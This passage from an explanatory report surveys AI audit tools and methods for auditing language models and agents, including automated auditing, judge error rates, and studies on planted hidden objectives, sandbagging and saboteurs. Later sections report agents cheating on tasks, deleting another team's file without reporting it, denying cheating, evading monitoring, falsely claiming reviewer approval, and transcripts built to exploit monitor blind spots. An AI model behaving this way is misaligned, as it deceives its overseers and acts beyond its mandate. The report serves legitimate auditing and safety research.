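The complaints about follow-through had less to do with tools. One auditor argued that people who design audits should put as much work into designing the penalties as the audits themselves. Ojewale and colleagues report that one interviewee had seen an audited organisation block publication of the results, and another had seen one unduly restrict an audit's scope. Interviewees also mentioned a lack of money to follow up on findings and maintain tools. One suggested giving tools an expiry date so that nobody would rely on an outdated one.

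### The count by lifecycle stage

Kuehnert and colleagues searched Google Scholar and Scopus and collected the top 100 results for each combination of terms such as "responsible AI auditing". After removing duplicates, they had 1,313 papers. They excluded papers on unrelated subjects, such as the use of AI in financial auditing, which left 416. From these, they kept only tools that were public, in English and designed for responsible AI, with concrete instructions and an identifiable user or stage. They rejected general principles as too abstract and single explanation methods as too narrow.

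The researchers ended up with 226 tools. Two of them independently labelled a small subset and agreed closely. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.883 for stages and 0.824 for users. The researchers worked alone on the remaining tools, so most labels depend on one person's judgement.

The researchers also found that the makers of only 82 of the 226 tools (36.3%) reported any check of their tool's usability or effectiveness. The paper gives the number of tools without a reported check as 151, but 226 minus 82 is 144, which also fits its figure of 63.7%.

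The next table covers only the 82 validated tools. The paper gives the percentages, and the numbers of tools follow from them.

| Lifecycle stage | Validated tools | Share of 82 |
|---|---|---|
| Value proposition | 14 | 17.1% |
| Problem formulation | 27 | 32.9% |
| Data collection | 41 | 50.0% |
| Data processing | 44 | 53.7% |
| Statistical modelling | 49 | 59.8% |
| Testing | 39 | 47.6% |
| Validation | 42 | 51.2% |
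| Deployment | 19 | 23.2% |
| Monitoring | 22 | 26.8% |

These counts add up to 297, so the average tool covers 3.6 stages. Most tools cover neighbouring stages in the middle of the lifecycle. Only three cover both value proposition and monitoring, and two of those, GAO's framework and Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist, cover all nine.

The imbalance between users is even greater. Of the validated tools, 78.0% are for developers and 53.7% are for designers, a group that includes product managers and compliance experts. By comparison, 18.3% are for organisational leaders, 11.0% for end-users and 9.8% (eight tools) for affected communities. For the ranking model, the end-users are recruiters and the affected communities are mainly applicants. Kuehnert and colleagues group auditors with people who test and install systems, under the label "deployers", so their survey does not show how many tools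 suit an external auditor.

The tools for affected communities also tend to come late in a system's life. One detects whether a developer used a person's writing to train a model, and another is a browser extension that shows who may be targeting someone with political advertisements. People learn these things only after the developer has used their writing or the advertiser has reached them. At the value proposition stage, when applicants could still object to having a ranking model at all, the survey found no validated tools for end-users and one for affected communities, Microsoft's Community Jury, in which the people a product would affect discuss it with its developers.

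Kuehnert and colleagues set a low standard for calling a tool "validated" in this survey. They accepted a test of the tool's code or a hypothetical case study. They count model cards as validated because of two such case studies, although later research found that the cards' emphasis on accuracy can lead people to overlook other harms. Experts may still have developed an "unvalidated" tool carefully, or independent researchers may have tested it later.

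The focus on validated tools may also exaggerate the imbalance, because stages in which tools are hard to test will have fewer validated ones. The makers of a fairness library can test it on a public dataset in an afternoon, but the makers of a procedure for deciding whether to build a system at all need a company that will let them watch the decision. This difference probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, since Kuehnert and colleagues describe the full set of 226 in similar terms.

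### The two surveys side by side

| | Ojewale and colleagues (preprint) | Kuehnert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 390 | 226, of which 82 validated |
| Main sources | Web searches, papers, reports, the researchers' own knowledge | Academic papers and five earlier reviews |
| Statements of principle | Included | Excluded |
| Fullest stages | Standards, performance analysis | Statistical modelling, data processing |
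| Emptiest stages | Audit communication, transparency infrastructure, advocacy | Value proposition, deployment, monitoring |
| Tools for affected people | 6 for setting standards with them | 8 validated tools for affected communities |

Standards have the most tools in Ojewale and colleagues' survey and no stage of their own in the other. Much of the difference comes from what each team counted as a tool. Without the 75 statements of principle and similar documents, Ojewale and colleagues would have about 109 tools for standards, slightly fewer than for performance analysis. Both surveys would then have the most tools for technical work on data and models.

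The agreement between the surveys is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Kuehnert and colleagues searched five reviews for tools, including the survey by Ojewale and colleagues. They applied their own criteria and labels, so they did more than repeat the older count, but any type of tool missing from the first survey was also more likely to be missing from the second.

The scales also measure different things, so more deployment tools would not make up for a lack of advocacy tools, or the reverse. A vendor has little help checking how recruiters use its scores when deployment tools are scarce, while a shortage of advocacy tools leaves applicants with little help acting on an auditor's findings.

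Both counts are getting old, and the one by audit stage stops in September 2023. The 2026 analysis of the OECD's catalogue covers newer tools but sorts them by objective, so it does not update either survey. One recent addition to the catalogue is a dataset that matches obligations under the EU AI Act with the evidence an auditor would expect. It would come under standards identification, which already had the most tools. A few new entries aren't enough to tell whether the overall balance has changed.

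### Whether a small number means a gap

A low count could reflect how the researchers searched. Ojewale and colleagues used English queries, and most of the tools they found came from Western organisations. They tried translated queries on other search engines, including China's Baidu, and added regional terms such as "African" to some searches, but early tests turned up nothing new. They concluded that there are probably other tools that their method could not find.

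However, the researchers gave extra attention to categories where they had found few tools, such as harms discovery, and spent less time on those where they had found many. This should have made the imbalance look smaller than it is. A bias towards English could have led them to miss some tools for communicating results, but it is unlikely to explain a ratio of 184 to 2.

A bigger problem is deciding what counts as a tool. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) describes the practice as "muddled and imprecise", and the definition of an audit tool is no clearer. Ojewale and colleagues counted general products such as Selenium and Westlaw, yet reported no tools for managing audit data, although auditors can clean a table of scores with ordinary data-analysis software. Auditors can likewise present their findings with a word processor or a charting program, but a search for "audit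 communication tool" would find neither. For data cleaning, the interviews are better evidence of a gap than the count of zero, because several auditors said the available software was not enough.

The counts also don't measure how much people use each tool. Among the surveyed tools with code on GitHub, the four that other developers had copied most were all for data collection, a stage with only 42 tools. Scrapy, a program for scraping websites, had 10,140 copies and Selenium had 7,762, while SHAP, the most copied performance analysis tool, had 2,993. Most of the people who copied Scrapy were probably not auditors, but one reliable scraper can still be more useful to an auditor than dozens of similar checklists.

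The counts also don't measure quality. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) analysed 37 publications and found that most evaluations tested whether people could use a tool, but few tested whether it changed how they developed AI. A team might find a fairness checklist clear and pleasant to use, complete every item, and still release the same ranking model.

An audit stage can have a tool and still be badly served, as a recent case from forensic science shows. Some crime laboratories use software to interpret mixed DNA samples, and the standard ASB 018 covers how they should validate it. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) compared the standard with laboratories' own validation work, using several of the stages from Ojewale and colleagues. It found gaps between the practices the standard is meant to encourage and those it allows. A catalogue would list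 ASB 018 as a tool for standards identification, but the entry would not show that a laboratory can comply with the standard and still carry out a poor audit.

A stage with many tools can still lack the one a particular auditor needs. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, which draws on the same interviews and survey, adds that many evaluation tools work in only one language. Its author helped develop tests in six languages, which showed that language models can perform much less reliably in some languages than in others. In *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Ryan and colleagues (2026) designed auditing tools with educators in Hawai'i, where public schools must include Hawaiian language and culture in their teaching. The educators' concerns included cultural misrepresentation, which an auditor could not detect by calculating selection rates.

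The strongest reason for caution is that some stages may need people, money or legal powers more than they need tools. Kun argues that accountability requires someone who can demand an explanation, discuss it and impose a sanction. He compares these steps with the seven audit stages and finds no stage for debate between the auditor and the audited organisation, or for updating the system afterwards. Ojewale and colleagues could not have counted tools for these missing stages, but adding the stages to their list would not give an auditor the power to make a vendor change its model.

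Auditors in the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues most often lacked a deadline for repairs. Software could track such a deadline, but it could not make the audited organisation accept one. A law could, but Verma and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act does not require independent external audits of all AI systems. *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (Wong, 2025) argues more generally that researchers should build infrastructure that supports ethical work in companies, rather than more tools. At the ranking model's vendor, this might mean giving the compliance department a budget and a fixed place in the release schedule.

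Ojewale and colleagues largely accept this point. Along with new tools, they recommend long-term funding, legal protection for auditors and training. Still, tools are a good way to fill some of the gaps they found. A public registry of audit reports would be fairly simple to build, although someone would have to persuade auditors and their clients to submit reports. Having just 14 validated tools for value proposition may be less of a problem than it seems, since a company needs only one good procedure for deciding whether to build a system, and a manager willing to say no.

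### Incident databases and the search for harms

The survey includes 43 tools for harms discovery, among them the well-known AI Incident Database and AIAAIC repository. Both collect reports of harm involving AI and let anyone search them. An auditor of the ranking model could look up hiring software, note who was harmed and how, and turn each type of failure into a test. For example, a report on Amazon's abandoned hiring algorithm would give the auditor a reason to submit matched applications from men and women.

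Ojewale and colleagues list three weaknesses of such databases. They mostly record harm after it has happened, they often rely on second-hand reports, and they may contain little information about causes. The creators of AIAAIC dispute how the research behind this criticism described their repository.

The reliance on reports matters a great deal for hiring, because rejected applicants seldom know that software ranked them. Suppose the ranking model wrongly rejects 2,000 women a year, one in 100 suspects the software, and one in 100 of those gets a journalist to write about it. A database that relies on news stories would then gain one report every five years. A chatbot that insulted 2,000 people would probably appear in it within days, since each person would see the insult and could post a screenshot. An auditor can therefore use a database to find harms worth testing for, but can't treat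 an absence of reports as a sign of safety or use the number of reports to compare the risks of two systems.

Other tools cover some of what the databases miss. Algorithm Tips lists systems in use in the United States that may deserve investigation, so an auditor doesn't have to wait for a report of harm. In a bug bounty, a company invites outsiders to look for faults, as Twitter did for the algorithm that cropped its users' pictures. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) lists risks and tags each by whether it is best assessed in the data, during training or after deployment. A comprehensive assessment typically covers between ten and thirty of them. The list helps auditors remember known risks, but a fault that nobody has thought of, such as software that garbles two-column CVs, may not be on any list.

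Interviewees most often suggested consulting the people a system affects. The survey found few tools designed for this. One is the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit from the American Civil Liberties Union of Washington. Interviewees also warned against consulting people for show and stressed that participants deserve fair pay. For the ranking model, an auditor would need to find rejected applicants, with the employer's help or through a public appeal, and pay them for their time, and a better database would not remove either difficulty.

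Several interviewees wanted the law to make companies disclose which AI systems they use, for what purpose, and what past audits found. Ojewale and colleagues also suggested requiring incident reports in a standard format. By 2026, some narrower reporting requirements existed. Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Since January 2026, a California law has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it exempts those reports from public records requests, so journalists cannot use them to choose what to audit. Neither requirement covers the vendor of a model that ranks warehouse applicants.

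## Tools for auditing language models and agents, since 2021

Fairness toolkits suit systems that do one task. The ranking model gives each application a score, so an auditor can check which applicants score above the cut-off. A language model, which writes text in response to instructions, can summarise the same application, draft the rejection email and advise the recruiter on pay. Since 2021, researchers, companies and governments have built separate tools for testing language models and, more recently, agents. Agents are language models connected to software that lets them act, for example by sending the email. At least 11 of the 20 newest entries in the OECD's catalogue in mid-November 2026 concerned language models or agents.

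### What changed when one model could do many tasks

Suppose the employer replaces the ranking model with a hiring assistant built on a commercial language model. Recruiters ask it questions in ordinary English, and it can search the applicant database and send emails.

The assistant may leave every choice to the recruiter, which gives an auditor no decisions to count. But it might still call a woman's CV "solid" and an identical CV from a man "impressive". The auditor must first decide which differences in wording matter and how to score them. EduFair-Bench, the benchmark for AI tutors in the OECD's catalogue, shows one way to do this. The tutors guide a simulated student through maths, physics and chemistry problems, and the test varies the student's gender, immigration background, first language and social class. A second language model scores every turn on five measures of teaching, and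 the benchmark's developers checked its scores against those of human raters. An auditor could similarly score the assistant's summaries of matched applications for warmth and detail.

The answers also vary from one run to the next, because language models usually choose each word partly at random. The assistant could summarize a CV fairly in one run and slant the summary in another, so the auditor has to repeat each question many times and report how often the answers are slanted.

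The employer's standing instructions for the assistant might favour people who can start immediately, and the connected database might reveal applicants' ages. An audit result therefore applies only to the tested combination of model version, instructions and connected software. A developer's tests of its own product, such as those in a system card, do not cover the employer's combination.

The table lists the main tools in the order in which they appeared.

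| Tool | First release | Who runs it | What the auditor gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language Model Evaluation Harness | 2021 | EleutherAI | Scores on standard benchmarks |
| HELM | 2022 | Stanford University | Several measures for each model and task |
| garak | 2023 | NVIDIA | Failure rates by type of weakness |
| PyRIT | 2024 | Microsoft | Scored records of test conversations |
| Inspect | 2024 | UK AI Security Institute | Scores and complete logs |
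| Project Moonshot | 2024 | AI Verify Foundation, Singapore | Benchmark scores and red-teaming records |
| AILuminate | 2024 | MLCommons | Safety grades |
| Petri | 2025 | Meridian Labs, since May 2026 | Conversations scored for many kinds of bad behaviour |

### Benchmark runners

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Research groups often ran the same benchmark with slightly different wording or scoring, which made their results hard to compare. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built the Language Model Evaluation Harness to standardise how benchmarks are run. The software stores each benchmark's questions, wording and scoring rule together, so anyone can run the same test on another model.

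Small choices in how a harness reads the model's answer still affect the score. Suppose the question is which of four applicants holds a forklift licence. The harness can compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the answers A, B, C and D, or it can let the model write a reply and search it for a letter. Comparing probabilities requires grey-box access, which many companies do not offer. Searching the reply works with black-box access, but the harness may mark a correct answer wrong because the model wrote the applicant's name instead of the letter.

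The first version of Stanford's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM) covered 30 models. Before HELM, each model had been tested on an average of only 17.9% of HELM's core tasks, and the Stanford team raised that to 96%. The team measured robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity, efficiency and calibration as well as accuracy, so readers could see whether a more accurate model was also more toxic.

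Benchmark runners are useful for comparing models but much less useful for judging a particular use. Even if the assistant's model scores well on questions about employment law, the assistant may not follow that law when a recruiter is in a hurry.

### Inspect

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, released Inspect in May 2024. A test in Inspect combines a set of tasks, a procedure for attempting them, and a scoring method. The procedure can have many steps and include software for the model to use, so Inspect suits agents as well as chatbots. Inspect also logs each attempt in detail.

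An auditor could test the hiring assistant by creating a copy of the employer's database with invented applicants and asking the assistant for a shortlist of ten. The log would contain every search the assistant made, and the auditor might find that it filtered applicants by age before reading any CVs. A second auditor could check that finding in the log without repeating the test. The test should run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the assistant's emails reach nobody.

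UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* (2026) names Apollo Research and METR among Inspect's users. Apollo, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, abandoned its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect. METR, a non-profit that measures what agents can do, built its testing platform on Inspect. The playbook itself covers what a team needs besides Inspect, such as a safe place to run untrusted code and a record of all requests to model providers. The institute says each team attempting serious tests has had to develop much of this from scratch.

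A companion collection, Inspect Evals, supplies more than 200 ready-made tests. Generality Labs, a London non-profit, maintains it, according to the organisation's *inspect-evals 0.30.0*. UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) still lists UK AISI as the author of Inspect itself. That version came out on 26 September 2026 and was the tenth release that month. Auditors who want their tests to be repeatable should therefore record the versions of both Inspect and the model.

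### Scanners and safety test suites

A scanner sends a model many prepared prompts, each meant to trigger a known type of failure, and checks the replies automatically. One such scanner, garak, began in 2023 and later moved to NVIDIA. It reports a failure rate for each type of weakness. Microsoft's PyRIT automates the repetitive parts of human red teams' conversations with a model and scores the replies, but the team decides what to test and what the results mean. Project Moonshot, from the foundation that maintains Singapore's AI Verify, combines benchmarks and red teaming in one package.

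MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, publishes AILuminate, which grades chatbots on how often they give unsafe answers to ordinary prompts. Its newer Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 runs a similar test with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. According to the OECD's description, it covers eleven categories of hazard and compares the results with a baseline. If two assistants each give unsafe answers to 20% of the jailbreak prompts, but one also fails on 10% of ordinary prompts and the other on only 1%, the first needs better safeguards in general, while the second is mainly vulnerable to jailbreaks.

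Prepared prompts become less useful over time because developers can train a model to handle them. The security start-up Gray Swan collects new ones through public contests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts in the November 2026 contest, of which 2.8% succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least resistant. Even against the most resistant model, a user who made 100 attempts would have about a 26% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent.

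### An automated audit, step by step

In the newest tools, a language model creates the test while running it. The best known is Petri, which Fronsdal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released alongside a report, also titled *Petri*, on tests of 14 models in 111 scenarios. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documents the current software.

The audit starts with a scenario, usually a short paragraph. Petri supplies more than 170, and users can write their own. For the hiring assistant, an auditor might describe a warehouse recruiter who hints that he would rather not interview older women. The auditor would then check whether the assistant goes along with him and whether it describes its shortlist honestly.

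An auditor model then builds a scenario from the paragraph. It creates the recruiter, writes standing instructions for the assistant and exchanges messages with it for up to 30 turns. When the assistant searches the database or sends an email, the auditor model simulates the result, so no real applicant is affected. If a conversation is unproductive, the auditor model can return to an earlier point and try a different approach.

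The target is the model under test, in this case the one behind the assistant. It receives only the conversation and the invented results.

A judge model reads the finished transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on as many as 38 built-in dimensions. One is unprompted sycophancy, where the target flatters the user or agrees too readily without encouragement. The judge must cite specific messages to justify every score. The auditor could add a dimension for unequal treatment of applicants.

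People then review the transcripts, usually starting with those that scored worst. They decide whether the target really misbehaved and whether it could do the same at the employer. They also look for mistakes by the auditor model, such as playing a recruiter unrealistically.

Running all the built-in scenarios typically takes a few hours and costs a noticeable amount in fees to model providers. Meridian Labs warns that providers may block accounts that generate too many harmful requests, so outside auditors can lose access here too.

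Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026, it handed the project to Meridian Labs, a non-profit whose founder also created Inspect (Sean Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, 2026). Anthropic wanted people across the industry to see the results as neutral. The transfer helps, but users still have to choose some company's models as auditor and judge, and Meridian Labs' own examples use Claude for both. A judge could share a blind spot with a target from the same developer. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reduced this risk by using auditor models from two companies and judges from three.

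The handover coincided with version 3.0, which works with two other tools. Bloom measures one chosen behaviour in depth, whereas Petri looks for many. Dish runs the audit with the target's real standing instructions and the software that would surround it in use. An earlier experiment suggests that using real materials makes audits harder to tell from genuine use. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor model real instructions, tool descriptions and code, and the audits' average realism score rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of cheating did not change significantly.

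Making tests more realistic can make their results harder to interpret. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic placed opportunities for misconduct later in the conversation and surrounded them with routine material. Some models missed these opportunities, so a lower misconduct score could reflect inattention. Anthropic also warns that capable models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour, which limits how much a good result shows about behaviour in real use.

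*ANCHOR* (2026) extends automated audits to agents that a user deliberately asks to cause harm. It found that existing auditor models either refused to play such a user or failed to get the tested models to do harmful work, which made those models look safer than they were.

### What the judge gets wrong

Suppose an automated audit of the hiring assistant produces 10,000 transcripts, and the assistant misbehaves in 1% of them. The judge catches 90% of the bad transcripts and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

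| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad transcripts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Acceptable transcripts | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only about 15% of the flags (90 of 585) are correct. An auditor who reported the judge's figure without checking it would claim that the assistant misbehaves 5.85% of the time, almost six times the true rate.

Catching every bad transcript would barely help, because still only 100 of the judge's 595 flags (17%) would be right. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% instead would help far more, because about 65% of the flags would be right.

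The judge's errors also make differences between models look smaller. If a second assistant misbehaved in 2% of transcripts, twice the first assistant's rate, the judge would flag 6.7% of its transcripts, compared with 5.85% for the first.

An auditor who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 1%. When bad behaviour is rare, a small error in the assumed false alarm rate can change the estimate a lot. If the auditor assumed a rate of 4% instead of 5%, the same flags would give an estimate of 2.2%. To measure the error rates well, people have to label a large sample of transcripts without seeing the judge's scores.

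Human review of the flagged transcripts removes false alarms but doesn't find the ten missed cases among the 9,415 unflagged transcripts. A reviewer who read 300 of those at random would have about a 27% chance of finding at least one. NIST faced the same limitation when it used a transcript-review tool to look for cheating in old test results. Its staff confirmed every case of successful cheating they reported, but said the tool could have missed others and asked readers to treat the figures as counts of detected cases.

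A judge's misses may also follow a pattern. In May 2026, Anthropic researchers released SLEIGHT-Bench, a collection of transcripts that exploit blind spots in the models used as monitors, according to the company's *Alignment Science Blog*. If a judge always overlooks one kind of misconduct, its 90% average overstates how well it detects that kind.

Even with a perfect judge, the true failure rate would remain uncertain. If it were 1%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). Seeing no failures in 300 trials is therefore compatible with a true rate of about 1%, which could mean 20 failures a day for an assistant that handles 2,000 applications daily. The trials must also resemble real use and be independent. An auditor learns less from thirty conversations in each of ten scenarios than from one conversation in each of 300.

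### How well auditor models find planted problems

Researchers can test an audit method by training an unwanted behavior into a model and checking whether auditors find it. Anthropic did this in March 2025 with a model trained to pursue a hidden objective. Three of the four research teams that investigated the model found the objective. Those three could inspect the model and its training data, while the fourth could only query it.

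People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore gave it to an auditor model, which can start afresh each time. It found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick with its first hypothesis, and the success rate rose to 42% when the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings. The researchers had developed this auditor on the same game they used to test it, so its score may be inflated. A second auditor model wrote tests for behaviours the researchers specified, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. A third searched widely without a specified target and found seven of ten planted behaviours, but people had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

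*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) addressed a harder problem, in which some models deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. Extra training could bring out a model's real ability, but it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so improvement alone does not prove that a model was hiding its ability.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) show the value of human review most clearly, in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and tested them alongside two harmless models. Anthropic's internal version of Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 scenarios. A researcher who did not know which models were which then had two hours to read the results, and identified all five correctly.

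The automated summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The judge had flagged individual acts of sabotage almost every time, but averaging the scores hid this evidence. For example, if ten transcripts out of 2,000 score 10 instead of 1, the average rises by only 0.045. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. The result is encouraging for audits that involve a person, but the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide.

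Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues ran the largest comparison, *AuditBench* (2026). They planted 14 behaviours, such as constant flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's interests, in versions of Meta's Llama 3.3. Two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model to conceal it gave 56 models. An auditor model investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses matched the planted behaviour.

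| Tools available to the auditor model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus the best tool for generating varied prompts in bulk | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a white-box method meant to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

More tools did not always help. After reading Petri's summaries, the auditor model sent questions to the target about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and it often followed false leads. In some runs it had the evidence but misread it. For example, one target grew more excitable as a conversation went on, and the auditor model labelled this sycophancy even though the summaries described it directly. Petri did help with some behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong, which the auditor model found in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries and 17 without.

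The white-box results give only mixed support to the argument that auditors need to see inside a model. White-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, but did slightly worse than chat alone on the models trained more strongly in concealment. Bricken and colleagues, by contrast, found that tools for inspecting a model's internals were key to winning their game. Sheshadri and colleagues based their targets mainly on one model and used a small auditor model, Claude Haiku 4.5. A stronger auditor might make better use of the same access.

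The employer can also use these success rates to judge how far to trust a clean result. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant's model has a hidden bad habit, and an auditor model that never raises false alarms finds nothing. If the auditor model has a 35.5% success rate, the employer should lower its estimate only to about 7%. With a 58% success rate, it should lower it to about 4%. Both auditor models and the models they test have improved since these experiments, and planted habits may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so the exact figures will not carry over.

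### Gray Swan's tracker of cheating by agents

Some tests show clear differences between models. On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan launched its tracker, which covers 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, where an agent finds a shortcut to a good score or an apparently finished task without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not file a report.

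The test has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, and Gray Swan runs every variant five times. The published figure is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The table lists seven of the 20 models, and some of its figures come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
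|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Chance cannot explain the gap between the top and bottom of this table. To average 62.8% over 25 scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 of them. The gap between the two OpenAI models is too small to mean much. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a buyer needs the result for the exact model.

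An average can also hide frequent cheating in one scenario. An agent that cheated in one run out of five in a single scenario, and never in the other 24, would score 0.8%. An employer whose work resembled that scenario should expect the agent to cheat 20% of the time.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them. As a result, outsiders cannot check whether the scenarios are fair or whether the scoring counts honest mistakes as cheating.

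How often a model cheats is more informative than whether it cheats at all. In July 2026 UK AISI tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). That result shows how widespread cheating was, but it would not help a buyer choose between the models. Most of the models also denied cheating when asked, so an auditor should check the logs rather than rely on the agent's own account.

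### Where coverage is thin

Almost all these tools fall under performance analysis in the audit stages, and under testing and validation in the lifecycle stages. Many measure a model's abilities, its safeguards against misuse and its behavior in simulated work. Far fewer cover languages other than English, social effects or use after release.

The six-language tests in *Technical AI Governance in Practice* showed that a good result in English is weak evidence about other languages. Translating the test prompts only partly solves this, because the judge may also be weaker in the other language. Suppose the hiring assistant misbehaves in 1% of both English and Spanish conversations, and the judge catches 90% of the bad ones in English but 60% in Spanish. After people remove the false alarms, the audit reports 0.9% for English and 0.6% for Spanish. The assistant looks a third safer in Spanish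 only because the judge missed more. An auditor needs Spanish-speaking reviewers to measure the judge's errors in Spanish.

Some newer tests do cover several languages. UK AISI released RealityTest in June 2026 to check whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when users ask. It covers five languages in text and speech, and draws on how real users ask the question.

Social effects are hard to test because they develop after the conversation ends. Gray Swan measures sycophancy and dark patterns (ways of manipulating users), on which Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% and 30.7%. These scores cover what a model writes, not whether recruiters stop reading applications after six months with an AI assistant or whether fewer older women apply. An auditor would need interviews, surveys and the employer's records from before and after the assistant's introduction to measure those effects.

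Most evidence on use after release comes from collected reports. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and used deception. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports and rates 121 (3.4%) as severe. Nobody has verified these reports, and a language model sorted them, so the sorting is subject to the same errors as scores from a language-model judge. As with the older incident databases, an auditor cannot calculate a failure rate from either collection.

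*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* comes closer to measuring a rate, because it examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. It found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2% of sessions and severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2%, though the two groups may overlap. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved their work. These rates apply to programming, and the employer would need logs of its own assistant to calculate one for hiring. It would also have to tell applicants and recruiters that auditors may read their conversations, which could change what they write.

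## Audits required by law and what they produced, since 2021

Most of the audits described so far were voluntary, and auditors often could not make an organisation fix what they found. A law could force companies to open their systems to auditors, publish the results and pay a penalty for ignoring them. New York City began to enforce a law on hiring software in 2023, but it required much less than some news outlets reported at the time. According to *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), those outlets said companies would have to prove their software was free of racial and gender bias.

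### New York City's Local Law 144

New York's city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since 5 July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to choose people for jobs or promotions must have it tested every year by an independent auditor with no financial stake in the tool or the employer. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The law does not place these duties on the software's vendor, which is often outside the city's jurisdiction.

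The auditor compares results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates the selection-rate ratio. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not cover age or disability. Cen and Alur point out that the rules also let the auditor decide how to access the tool and what evidence to collect.

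A ratio based on the median score can miss a larger disparity at the employer's actual cut-off. Suppose the ranking model scores 95 of 200 women and 105 of 200 men above the median. The scoring rates are 47.5% and 52.5%, so the published ratio would be 0.90. But if 60 women and 90 men clear the employer's cut-off, the ratio there is 0.67. The employer could comply with the law without calculating the second ratio.

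### Why a missing report proves little

In late 2023, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for audit reports and notices as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The resulting paper, *Null Compliance*, covers 391 employers. Of these, 18 had published audit reports, 13 had published notices, and 11 had published both.

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, which applies only if an employer relies on a tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion from other evidence, such as a recruiter's judgement. Two employers could therefore use the same ranking model and only one would need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and outsiders can't see how much weight a recruiter gives to a score. Some employers may not use such tools at all,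 and others may notify candidates by email. Researchers can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that don't, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. The law had changed that company's behaviour, but a count of audit reports would not show this. Most employers in the sample had hired graduates of Cornell University, so the results may not apply to warehouse jobs.

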